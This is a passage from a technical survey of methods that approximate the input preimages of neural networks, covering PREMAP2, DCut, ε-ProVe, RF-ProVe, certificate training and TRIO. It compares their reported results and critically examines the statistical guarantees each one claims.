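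For neurons in deeper layers, the linear split conditions enclose the subregion but can also admit points outside it, so the program runs the network on each new point and discards the point if a split neuron has the wrong sign. The volume estimates therefore describe sets defined by the neurons' true signs, which are generally not polytopes after such a split.

### Scoring neurons by how much a split would remove

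The three new scores depend on how strongly a neuron affects the output, unlike the original rule of even division. Let a be the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound on the output, and let its input h range from l to u, with l < 0 < u. On the side where h ≤ 0, the neuron outputs exactly 0, so the scores estimate how much uncertainty the split would remove there.

- "Area" is |a·l·u|. The triangle between ReLU and its chord has area −l·u/2, so this score is proportional to the triangle's area times the neuron's influence.
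- "Under" is |a·l|. If the lower line has slope 1, it falls furthest below ReLU at h = l, where the error is −l.
- "Extra" is the average of |a·h| over the sample points with negative h. It measures the same error as "under", but at typical inputs instead of the worst one.

If the output must satisfy several conditions, the program adds up the values for all of them. It then divides each neuron's score by the largest score, so that every score lies between 0 and 1.

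Suppose neuron P ranges from −1 to 1 and has a coefficient of 0.01. It is negative at half the sample points, where it averages −0.5. Neuron Q ranges from −2 to 3 and has a coefficient of 1. It is negative at a fifth of the points, where it also averages −0.5.

| Score | P | Q |
|---|---|---|
| Even division | 1 | 0.4 |
| Area, before scaling | 0.01 | 6 |
| Under, before scaling | 0.01 | 2 |
| Extra, before scaling | 0.005 | 0.5 |

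The old rule chooses P, although splitting it can hardly change the output. All three new scores choose Q.

Björklund and colleagues tested 12 candidate scores by running the program on random images and patches with random weights on the scores, then fitting a linear model to the results. The even-division score was among the worst, since runs tended to be longer when it had more weight. So was "lower", a score based only on −l that they trace to Beta-CROWN. The combination of area, under and extra did best, and adding any fourth score they tried made the fitted result worse.

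They then searched for the best weights and settled on values near 1 for area, 0.75 for under and 1 for extra. The exact weights are not well established, because the five best settings had predicted times between 0.715 and 0.726 of the average, each with an uncertainty of about 0.4. When they repeated the search for the later version, several of the best combinations also included "gap", the chord's error at h = 0.

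### Skipping a side with no sample points

Sometimes every sample point falls on one side of a split. The other side may be empty, with bounds too loose to prove it, or it may be so small that no sample point landed in it. The program skips that side in both cases.

Skipping a region doesn't affect the soundness of an inner approximation, because leaving out inputs can't add a wrong one. It can reduce coverage, but the reported figure doesn't show the loss because no sample point lies in the skipped region, so the region adds nothing to the estimated volume of either the preimage or the approximation.

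If 1,000 independent points all fall on one side, then with 95% confidence the other side fills less than about 0.3% of the subregion. Skipping that side once hardly matters, but 20 successive skips could lose several percent. Skipping also breaks the completeness argument for neuron splitting, because the final pieces may no longer add up to the exact preimage.

An outer approximation, by contrast, becomes unsound if it drops a region that contains even one wanted input, so a program that doesn't analyze a region must keep all of it in the approximation.

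### Results on images

The main tests used photographs of traffic signs, with further tests on house numbers and on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images of animals and vehicles. The researchers chose images and patch positions at random. Each run used one graphics card and stopped after ten minutes, or earlier if the estimated coverage reached 90%.

The trained networks are a fully connected one with three hidden layers of 300 neurons and a convolutional one whose first layer alone has 30 × 30 × 32 = 28,800 neurons. Most of those 28,800 neurons stay constant in any one test. The first layer's filters are 3 × 3 pixels, so changing a 6 × 6 patch affects at most 8 × 8 positions, or 8 × 8 × 32 = 2,048 neurons.

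The next table compares the new program with the original PREMAP on traffic signs. "Hard" cases are those that did not reach the target in a single iteration.

| Network | Cases | Reached 90%, new | Old | Average coverage, new | Old | Average time, new | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | all 500 | 408 | 351 | 85.0% | 71.4% | 121 s | 188 s |
| Fully connected | 292 hard | 174 | 61 | 71.8% | 31.8% | 225 s | 441 s |
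| Convolutional | all 500 | 358 | 244 | 75.1% | 50.1% | 187 s | 314 s |
| Convolutional | 342 hard | 185 | 54 | 62.6% | 19.7% | 282 s | 498 s |

On the convolutional network, the new program completed more than three times as many hard cases as the old one. However, the two programs' average times can't both describe the same 342 cases. At an average of 498 seconds, the old program would have spent about 170,000 seconds on those cases, more than the 157,000 seconds it spent on all 500. The figures fit if each program's average excludes the cases it solved immediately. That would leave about 327 hard cases for the new program and 310 for the old one, with success rates of 57% and 17%. The comparison on all 500 cases avoids this problem. The new program completed 358 of them and the old one completed 244.

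Patches near the centre took longer than patches near the edge, especially for traffic signs and house numbers, which usually fill the middle of the image. Zhang and colleagues had found the same with handwritten digits.

The meaning of these results also depends on the output condition. The code's documentation, reproduced on Ecosyste.ms, includes an example patch test on a convolutional network. The test requires the correct class to outscore only the class that scored second-highest on the original image. If the published tests used this setting, a filling could count as wanted even though the network assigns it to a third class.

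### Results on controllers

Björklund and colleagues also ran both programs on the earlier control tasks, using neuron splitting instead of input splitting. They set the coverage target at 90% for parking and collision avoidance, and at 75% for the other three tasks. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Task | Coverage, new | Old | Subregions, new | Old | Time, new | Old |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
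| Parking | 91.8% | 91.6% | 2 | 3 | 0.05 s | 0.39 s |
| Collision avoidance | 93.1% | 90.5% | 17 | 21 | 0.16 s | 5.57 s |
| Lander | 75.0% | 57.4% | 814 | 2,746 | 36.6 s | 600 s (limit) |
| Pole | 75.0% | 42.4% | 1,851 | 1,602 | 118 s | 600 s (limit) |
| Formation | 20.7% | 0.0% | 4,743 | 1,159 | 596 s | 600 s (limit) |

Part of the gain comes from speed. On the last three tasks, the new program processed four to six times as many subregions per second, partly because it worked on two at once. It also chose better splits, reaching higher coverage on the lander task with less than a third as many subregions.

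Neuron splitting is still a poor choice for the formation controller. In the 2025 PREMAP tests, input splitting reached 75% coverage in three to ten minutes on this controller and in 13 to 31 seconds on the pole, although the input ranges may differ between the papers.

### Which changes helped most

The researchers ran the program with the backward tightening, with the new scores, with both, and with neither. Each change alone increased coverage, the new scores by more, and using both gave the best results. They didn't test the extra sampling separately, so its contribution is unknown.

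Tightening looks less useful in the later version. The new scores again helped most, and the program's shortcuts also helped considerably. Tightening had only a minor effect because of the time it takes, and the paper suggests turning it off for larger networks.

### Maps of where a patch matters

A common way to explain an image classifier's decision is to cover part of the image and see whether the answer changes. The result depends on what covers it, since a grey square and a black one may have different effects. Björklund and colleagues place a 4 × 4 patch at each position on a grid and consider every possible way of filling it. For each position, they record the estimated share of fillings that keep the answer correct, the coverage reached and the number of splits.

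At every position on a speed-limit sign containing a 5, most fillings left the network's answer unchanged. The other two maps showed that patches around the 5 needed more splits and that coverage stayed low near the places where two patches could turn the 5 into an 8. The researchers take this as a sign that the network is highly nonlinear there.

Only the last two maps need a preimage method. Running the network on random fillings is enough to estimate what share of them are safe. The number of splits and the coverage both measure how hard the network is to bound, which may be related to a pixel's importance but isn't the same thing.

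The later version reports tests of the maps on composite images, each made of one traffic sign and three unrelated pictures. Every patch that the map of safe shares highlighted lay in the sign's quadrant, but for about a fifth of the images no patch changed the answer, so that map gave no ranking. For those images, ranking the patches by the program's running time brought the results close to those of SHAP, the best of the three standard explanation methods in the comparison. Those methods take a few seconds at most, while computing a map on a grid of 64 patches, with a limit of ten minutes each, can take more than ten hours.

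### Unequal weights and outliers

Measuring volume uniformly gives random coloured noise the same weight as a realistic sticker, but the later version can weight the sample points instead. In one test on a dark photograph, the researchers allowed every colour but gave less weight to pixels brighter than any in the original image.

Weighting makes the estimates less precise if a few points have most of the weight. The researchers measure this by the effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted points that would give the same precision, as a fraction of the points drawn. It was at least 0.3 for the dark photograph. In a fairness test that used a realistic distribution of people's characteristics, it was about 0.04 for women and 0.07 for men. At 0.04, 10,000 weighted points are as precise as about 400 equally weighted ones, so an estimated proportion near one half has a typical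 error of 2.5 percentage points.

The fairness test compared how often a network predicts a high income for women and for men. On a network with two hidden neurons, PREMAP2 split both neurons, so its inner and outer approximations were identical. Its results still varied between runs because it estimates volumes by sampling. The branch-and-bound program by Boetius and colleagues left a small gap between its lower and upper bounds, but it calculates probabilities without sampling.

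On a larger network, PREMAP2 finished in about 35 seconds, with an upper estimate of 0.532 for women and a lower estimate of 0.669 for men. The other program timed out after ten minutes with wider bounds. The paper concludes that the network violates a parity limit of 0.15, but this doesn't follow if the limit applies to the difference between the rates, because the two estimates differ by only 0.137.

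On Kotha and colleagues' two-input outlier detector, PREMAP2 computed an outer approximation with a coverage of 1.1 in 2.9 seconds without a graphics card, while INVPROP took 12 seconds with one to reach a looser 1.14. PREMAP2 also found an inner approximation with 90% coverage in 6.9 seconds. This approximation contains only inputs that the network certainly doesn't treat as outliers.

### Cutting along slanted planes

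*Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification* (Hjort and Rezine, 2026) presents DCut, a program that cuts the input space along the slanted boundary where a neuron switches on or off, rather than parallel to the axes. Each cut is a hyperplane, which is a flat boundary in any number of dimensions. DCut gives yes-or-no results and doesn't compute preimages.

Their example is a network that computes the larger of two inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1, as

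ReLU(x) + ReLU(y − x).

The task is to prove that the output never exceeds 1. On the whole square, the chord for the second neuron gives an upper bound of 3/2. Halving the range of x towards 1 n times lowers the bound to (2ⁿ + 2)/(2ⁿ + 1), which stays above 1 for every n. The line y = x runs through the box at the corner (1, 1) however small the box becomes.

One cut along y = x solves the problem, because the output is exactly y on one side and x on the other. Standard bounding methods require a box, so DCut rotates the coordinates so that the cut is parallel to an axis and uses linear programs to find the new limits. The rotated box is larger than the half it encloses, and the first pass still gives 3/2. But the second neuron's sign is now known, and repeating the calculation in the original coordinates gives a bound of 1.

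For neurons in deeper layers, DCut creates up to three parts: one where the linear bounds prove that the neuron is on, one where they prove it is off, and the strip in between, which DCut cuts further. The same division would let PREMAP produce true polytopes after a deep neuron split.

Hjort and Rezine compared DCut with ReluVal, a 2018 verifier that splits inputs along the axes, on collision avoidance networks with five inputs and 300 hidden neurons. DCut needed fewer subproblems in 93.5% of cases, including one where it verified 64 instead of 33,000. But it was faster in only 11.6% of cases, because solving the linear programs takes time. Each new subregion requires two linear programs per input to find both limits of every rotated coordinate, which means ten for these networks and would mean 216 for a 6 × 6 colour patch, which has 108 inputs.

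## Probabilistic methods that allow a small error (2024–2026)

On hard problems, PREMAP and its successor need hundreds of polytopes to cover three quarters of the preimage, because no polytope may contain an unwanted input. Programs by researchers at the University of Verona instead return boxes that may contain a small share of unwanted inputs, and they use random sampling to limit that share.

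Marzari and colleagues make the case for this in their paper on RF-ProVe, the newer of two such programs. Exact enumeration is #P-hard, so it can't scale. Sound methods avoid enumeration, but no theorem tells a user beforehand how much they will cover after a given amount of work. The program has to keep estimating its coverage as it runs, which may take very long. The Verona group therefore changes the task. The user chooses a coverage c, an error ε and a risk δ, and the program should return boxes for which, with probability at least 1 − δ,

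wanted volume in the boxes ÷ volume of the preimage ≥ c

unwanted volume in the boxes ÷ volume of the boxes ≤ ε.

In *Probabilistically Tightened Linear Relaxation-based Perturbation Analysis for Neural Network Verification*, Marzari, Cicalese and Farinelli (2025) present probabilistic methods as a complement to formal ones for cases that formal verifiers can't settle.

### How many samples a box needs

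Both programs rely on a result about tolerance limits that the statistician Samuel Wilks published in 1942. Suppose the wanted share of a box is below R. Then n independent random points from the box all turn out wanted with probability less than Rⁿ. Setting Rⁿ equal to the risk δ gives

n = ln δ ÷ ln R.

For δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995, n is 1,379 points. If all of them are wanted, then with 99.9% confidence at most 0.5% of the box is unwanted. n doesn't depend on the number of inputs or the size of the network.

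In the two-neuron example, the left half of the square contains only wanted inputs. Moving its right edge from x₁ = 0 to x₁ = 0.1 adds two unwanted triangles in the right-hand corners, with a total area of 0.01. The box has area 2.2, so 0.45% of it is unwanted. That is within the limit, but the box would pass the test only about 0.2% of the time. With the edge at x₁ = 0.02, the unwanted share is 0.02% and the box passes 76% of the time. The test therefore rejects many acceptable boxes, and those that pass usually have much less error than the limit allows.

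### ε-ProVe

Marzari and colleagues presented ε-ProVe at the AAAI conference in 2024. The program draws 3,500 random points from a box and records the smallest and largest values of g among them. It accepts the box if the smallest value is at least 0 and rejects it if the largest is below 0. Otherwise, it cuts the box in two and repeats the test on each half. It leaves out boxes that are still undecided at a minimum size.

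ε-ProVe estimates the range of g using only a sample of ordinary runs of the network. It underestimates the range, since the sample may miss the true minimum, whereas a formal verifier overestimates the range to guarantee that every value is included.

The program also uses the sample points to choose its cuts, looking for the input and position that best separate wanted from unwanted points. On one collision avoidance network, this rule produced 2,462 boxes in 27 seconds, while cutting a randomly chosen input produced 22,853 in over four minutes.

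With thousands of boxes, a 0.1% risk for each would make some failures likely. ε-ProVe accounts for this by bounding the probability that all the limits hold together, which is at least (1 − Rⁿ)ᵐ if each of m boxes passes a separate test. Keeping that probability at 99.9% for 10,000 boxes takes about 3,220 points per box, 2.3 times as many as for a single box.

On three small networks with two inputs, ε-ProVe took less than half a second, while the exact counter took over three hours.

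| Network | Boxes | Share of the input box, ε-ProVe | Exact safe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 335 | 78.50% | 79.1% |
| Second | 251 | 43.69% | 44.46% |
| Third | 252 | 31.07% | 31.72% |

These figures correspond to about 98% or 99% coverage. On 32 collision avoidance networks with five inputs, the boxes came within 2.7% of the safe volume estimated from a million random points, and every run took less than 30 seconds. For a robot navigation controller with 22 inputs, the gap was about 4% to 5%.

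The researchers then ran the exact counter on each of the third network's 252 boxes. Only two contained unwanted inputs, which made up 0.031% of one box and 0.049% of the other. The paper compares these shares with a limit of 0.05%, but R = 0.995 allows 0.5%, so even the worse box had about a tenth of the permitted error.

ε-ProVe also has a theorem about coverage, but the tests don't meet its conditions. A small wanted region can lie inside a larger box where every sampled point is unwanted, and the program then discards both. To exclude this, the theorem requires the smallest permitted box to fill more than 1 − R of the input box. With R = 0.995, that leaves room for fewer than 200 boxes. All three networks in the table needed more, and some of the collision avoidance networks needed over 2,000.

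### RF-ProVe step by step

ε-ProVe's main weakness is fragmentation. It builds a single tree of cuts, and each cut divides everything below it, so a large wanted region can end up in many pieces. On difficult problems the program can run out of memory. Marzari and colleagues published RF-ProVe in the AAAI proceedings in March 2026 to get fewer and larger boxes. It borrows from random forests, a machine-learning method that trains many decision trees on different random samples of the same data.

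1. Draw 20,000 random points from the input box and use the network to label each one as wanted or unwanted.
2. Train a set of decision trees on random resamples of these points. Each tree cuts the box parallel to the axes, choosing cuts that separate wanted from unwanted points as cleanly as possible. No path through a tree has more than five cuts.
3. Take the leaves, which are the final pieces of each tree, and keep those that contain only wanted training points. Every such leaf is a box.
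4. Calculate n = ln δ ÷ ln R. Accept a leaf immediately if it already contains n training points. Otherwise draw n new points from it and accept it only if all of them are wanted.
5. Remove duplicate boxes, including any that lie wholly inside another.
6. Estimate the coverage on new random points, and stop once it reaches the target. If it doesn't, continue with the next tree.

Different trees cut in different places, so one tree can recover a region that another has split up. The boxes may overlap, unlike PREMAP's polytopes and ε-ProVe's boxes.

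RF-ProVe must test its leaves on new points, because a leaf with few training points can easily look pure by chance. On the formation controller, this test reduced the unwanted share of the returned volume from 3.43% to 0.3% and the number of boxes from 308 to 136, with about the same coverage. On the lunar lander, it reduced the unwanted share from 3.54% to 0.3%. The test roughly doubled the running time on the formation controller and tripled it on the lunar lander.

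### Comparison with PREMAP

Marzari and colleagues compared the programs with δ = 0.001 and R = 0.995 and averaged RF-ProVe's results over three runs. They set a coverage target of 90% for collision avoidance and the formation controller (which they call Dubinsrejoin), and 75% for the other two tasks.

| Task | Program | Pieces | Estimated coverage | Error | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | PREMAP | 15 | 90.8% | 0 | 12.8 s |
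| | ε-ProVe | 122 | 90.5% | 0.02% | 0.65 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 15 | 90.5% | 0.06% | 0.3 s |
| Pole | PREMAP | 66 | 75.5% | 0 | 32 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 72 | 76.5% | 0.27% | 2 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 22 | 76.8% | 0.3% | 4.5 s |
| Lander | PREMAP | 97 | 75.1% | 0 | 85 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 440 | 76.5% | 0.5% | 12 s |
| | RF-ProVe | 42 | 75.6% | 0.3% | 59 s |
| Formation | PREMAP | 1,002 | 78.7% | 0 | 656 s |
| | ε-ProVe | 4,929 | 85.0% | 0.3% | 260 s |
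| | RF-ProVe | 136 | 90.1% | 0.3% | 66 s |

The difference is largest for the formation controller. RF-ProVe covered 90.08% of the preimage with 136 boxes in 66 seconds, while PREMAP covered 78.7% with 1,002 polytopes in almost 11 minutes. Given that count, PREMAP seems to have stopped at a limit of about 1,000 splits, so more time might have raised its coverage. ε-ProVe ran out of memory before reaching the target.

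On the lander, RF-ProVe's main advantage over PREMAP is that it returns fewer pieces, and ε-ProVe was almost five times faster than RF-ProVe. The paper says that all the programs return axis-aligned boxes, but PREMAP returns polytopes with slanted faces, so the counts are not directly comparable. Boxes are easier to read, which favours RF-ProVe, but its boxes can overlap, so a user who needs disjoint pieces would have to cut them up further.

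### Does the confidence apply to a box or to the whole set?

The task definition requires an error below ε across the whole returned set, with probability 1 − δ. RF-ProVe's formula for the sample size n does not depend on the number of boxes, so its δ applies to each box separately. The paper's total of under 1.5 million points for 1,024 boxes confirms this, since 1,379 points per box comes to 1.41 million.

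If all 136 boxes for the formation controller had a 0.1% risk of exceeding the error limit, the chance that at least one did so would be about 13%. This calculation should also count every box tested, not only those accepted. The remedy, which ε-ProVe already uses, is to divide δ by the number of boxes. Dividing by 32,000, the largest number that the paper considers, raises n from 1,379 to 3,448.

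Overlap causes a separate problem, because the proof adds up the volumes of the boxes as if they were disjoint. Suppose two boxes of area 1 share an area of 0.9, and each has an unwanted area of 0.005 in the part it doesn't share. Each box is exactly at the 0.5% limit, but their union has an area of 1.1 and an unwanted area of 0.01, which is an error of 0.91%.

The shortcut in step 4 weakens the guarantee further. Wilks's result requires that the box was chosen independently of the sample, but the tree placed its cuts so that all the training points in the leaf would be wanted. A leaf needs about 7% of the training points to skip the new test, so the shortcut applies to the largest boxes, which contribute most to the total error. A box with an error of 0.3% would pass a new test only about 1.6% of the time, yet the average error is 0.3% on three of the four tasks. Untested large boxes could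 explain that average, as could overlap or a shortage of purer candidates.

A final test of the whole union would avoid all three problems. The program would draw new points uniformly from the finished set and count the unwanted ones. If 36 of 12,000 points were unwanted, or 0.3%, we could say with 99.9% confidence that the union's error is below 0.5%. For these networks, 12,000 extra runs take very little time.

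### The coverage theorem and the experiments

RF-ProVe's coverage theorem applies to an input box with sides of length 1 and a preimage made up of disjoint boxes. Every side of these disjoint boxes must be at least kξ long, where k is at least 3 and ξ is the finest width that the trees can resolve. With N inputs, RF-ProVe then covers at least ((k − 2)/k)ᴺ of the preimage with high probability.

The theorem needs enough training points for every cell of width ξ to receive about n of them. This takes more than n/ξᴺ points. The paper sets ξ = 2⁻ᴰ for trees of depth D, so ξ is 1/32 at the depth of five used in the experiments. For the formation controller, with eight inputs, the theorem requires more than

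1,379 × 32⁸ ≈ 1.5 × 10¹⁵

training points. At a million network runs per second, labelling them would take 48 years. The experiments used 20,000. Even with the three free inputs of the collision avoidance task, the theorem requires 45 million.

More points alone would not guarantee the 90% coverage targets. No side can be longer than 1, so k is at most 32 when ξ = 1/32. The theorem's best possible guarantee is therefore (30/32)⁸, or 60%, for eight inputs and 82% for three.

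The assumption about shape also fails, because a ReLU network's preimage usually has slanted edges, like the hexagon in the two-neuron example, and no finite set of boxes fills such a shape exactly. The proof also assumes that the trees keep cutting until every leaf is pure, but trees limited to five cuts stop earlier, and with eight inputs, five cuts are too few to split every coordinate.

In practice, the tolerance-limit guarantee applies to each box that passed a test on new points, and it states with 99.9% confidence that at most 0.5% of that box is unwanted. The 90.08% coverage is an estimate from 10,000 random points, as PREMAP's coverage is. Marzari and colleagues criticise sound methods for having to check their coverage by sampling as they run, but RF-ProVe does the same.

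In tests on synthetic problems with up to 30 inputs, RF-ProVe kept its coverage above 75% and its error below 5%, again with 20,000 training points. The researchers left out images, arguing that boxes of pixel values have no meaning useful for a safety analysis.

### What a small error can hide

Björklund and colleagues describe the guarantees of their method as "exact (not statistical)", since every input in the returned set has a wanted output. Their volume figures are statistical estimates, but an error in them can't put an input with an unwanted output in the set. The 2026 version of PREMAP2 gives confidence intervals for these estimates by bootstrapping, which means resampling the random points many times and recalculating the volume each time. With 2,000 points, the 90% intervals were less than one percentage point wide for most tasks.

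An error of 0.3% inside the set is more serious, because the unwanted inputs aren't spread evenly. In the two-neuron example, they all lie in two corners of the box. A system that starts in one of those corners fails every time, however small the corners are. If a controller encountered 1,000 independent states drawn evenly from such a set, the chance of at least one wrong action would be 95%. Real states depend on the ones before them, so they may stay away from the bad corners or remain in one.

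Marzari and colleagues acknowledge that tolerance limits restrict how many points violate a bound but not by how much, so a violation might be a near tie between two actions or a disastrous choice. To address this, their verifier estimates each neuron's range from samples and then computes linear bounds from these narrower ranges. They use extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to bound how far the true minimum could lie below the sampled one. The resulting bounds are tighter than sound ones but hold only with a stated confidence. PREMAP could use them to obtain larger polytopes, whose guarantees would then also be probabilistic.

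Part of the problem comes from measuring error by volume. Wilks's rule works for any distribution from which one can draw independent points, so engineers could instead sample the states a controller encounters in use. The 0.5% limit would then apply to those states rather than to volume, but it still wouldn't protect against a rare, disastrous state.

The two approaches can also work together. Checking whether a box contains only wanted inputs is an ordinary yes-or-no verification problem, so a program could use RF-ProVe to propose boxes and a verifier to check each one. It would keep only the boxes that pass and shrink or split the rest, producing a sound inner approximation. In exact counts, 250 of ε-ProVe's 252 boxes contained no unwanted inputs, which is encouraging, but RF-ProVe's measured errors suggest that more of its boxes would need trimming.

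### Finding mistakes during training

In their October 2026 work on training safety certificates, Clement and colleagues check every sampled state exactly, so errors inside the boxes do little harm. Every state that the final network certifies must satisfy the safety constraints, and the next state must also be certified. If both conditions hold everywhere, a system that starts in the certified region never leaves it.

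An earlier method searches for violations by following gradients from individual states, so it tends to find isolated violations near those states. Clement and colleagues instead train decision trees, as in RF-ProVe, to enclose whole regions of violations. When the search stops finding violations, they use a mixed-integer program to try to prove both conditions over the entire state space.

The table compares the two methods. The certified share is the fraction of truly safe states that the final certificate includes, averaged over three runs.

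| Task | State variables | Certified share, gradients | Certified share, boxes | Time, gradients | Time, boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 96.9% | 97.4% | 219 s | 108 s |
| Unicycle | 3 | 94.3% | 94.6% | 5,793 s | 1,287 s |
| Racing car | 4 | none | 61.6% | timeout | 1,729 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | 45.9% | 45.0% | 8,326 s | 1,970 s |
| Robot arm | 6 | 49.0% | 69.9% | 7,955 s | 1,732 s |

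The boxes saved time on every task and greatly enlarged the certified region for the robot arm. They did not do the same for the pole, where the researchers found that axis-aligned boxes fit the curved edge of the violation region poorly. Drawing states uniformly from the whole space worked less well than using the boxes. On the robot arm, it produced no verified certificate within 5,000 training steps, while the boxes led to one in about 2,130.

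The racing-car certificate also served as a safety filter that overrides the steering when the next state would leave the certified region. In five simulated runs with obstacles, the ordinary controller crashed every time and the backup controller crashed four times. With the filter, the car completed all five runs without crashing, though the filter intervened 58% of the time on average. A physical model car then avoided six obstacles on a new track. The proof covers a neural network model of the car's motion, so it applies to the real car only as far as that model is accurate.

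### Models designed to have exact preimages

Hess and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Representation Learning for Exact Preimages*, avoid approximating the preimage by choosing a different kind of model. Their method, TRIO, learns a function of the form

F(x) = the smallest of βᵣ + φᵣ(dᵣ(x)) over r = 1, …, Q.

Each of the Q components has a centre, and dᵣ(x) is the distance from x to that centre, with some directions stretched more than others. The function φᵣ starts at 0, always increases, and can be a neural network. The constant βᵣ is the component's lowest value.

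F(x) is at most t when at least one component is at most t, and a component is at most t when x lies close enough to its centre. The points within a given stretched distance of a centre form an ellipsoid, so the preimage of "F(x) is at most t" is a union of at most Q ellipsoids. To find each ellipsoid's size, the program only has to invert φᵣ, a function of a single number.

For example, let x be a single number and let F(x) be the smaller of x² and 3 + (x − 5)². For t = 4, the first component gives the interval from −2 to 2 and the second gives the interval from 4 to 6, so the preimage is their union. For t = 1, the preimage is just the interval from −1 to 1, because the second component is never below 3.

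Hess and Feuerriegel compared TRIO with PREMAP2 on a standard test function with two inputs and several separate low regions. They trained a TRIO model and, for PREMAP2, an ordinary network. PREMAP2 covered 42% of its network's preimage in 7 seconds and 80% in 117 seconds, and doubling that time brought no further gain. TRIO produced its model's entire preimage in about 0.01 seconds.

Coverage of 100% here is relative to the learned model. To compare with the true function, the researchers divided the area that the learned and true sets share by the area of their union. TRIO scored 0.96 and PREMAP2 0.80, so even TRIO's preimage, which is exact for its learned model, differed slightly from the true set. PREMAP2 analyses an already trained network, whereas TRIO requires training a new model of this particular form.

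TRIO can give a sound inner approximation of the true preimage if its prediction error is known to be at most e everywhere. Any input with a predicted value F(x) ≤ t − e then has a true value of at most t. A low average error on test data doesn't prove that the error stays within e, because the largest error may lie between the test points. Reducing the error can also take many more components. For functions that change at a limited rate, the paper proves that the error shrinks at least as fast as Q^(−1/d), where Q is the number of components and d is the number of inputs. At that rate, halving the error takes four times as many components with two inputs and 256 times as many with eight.
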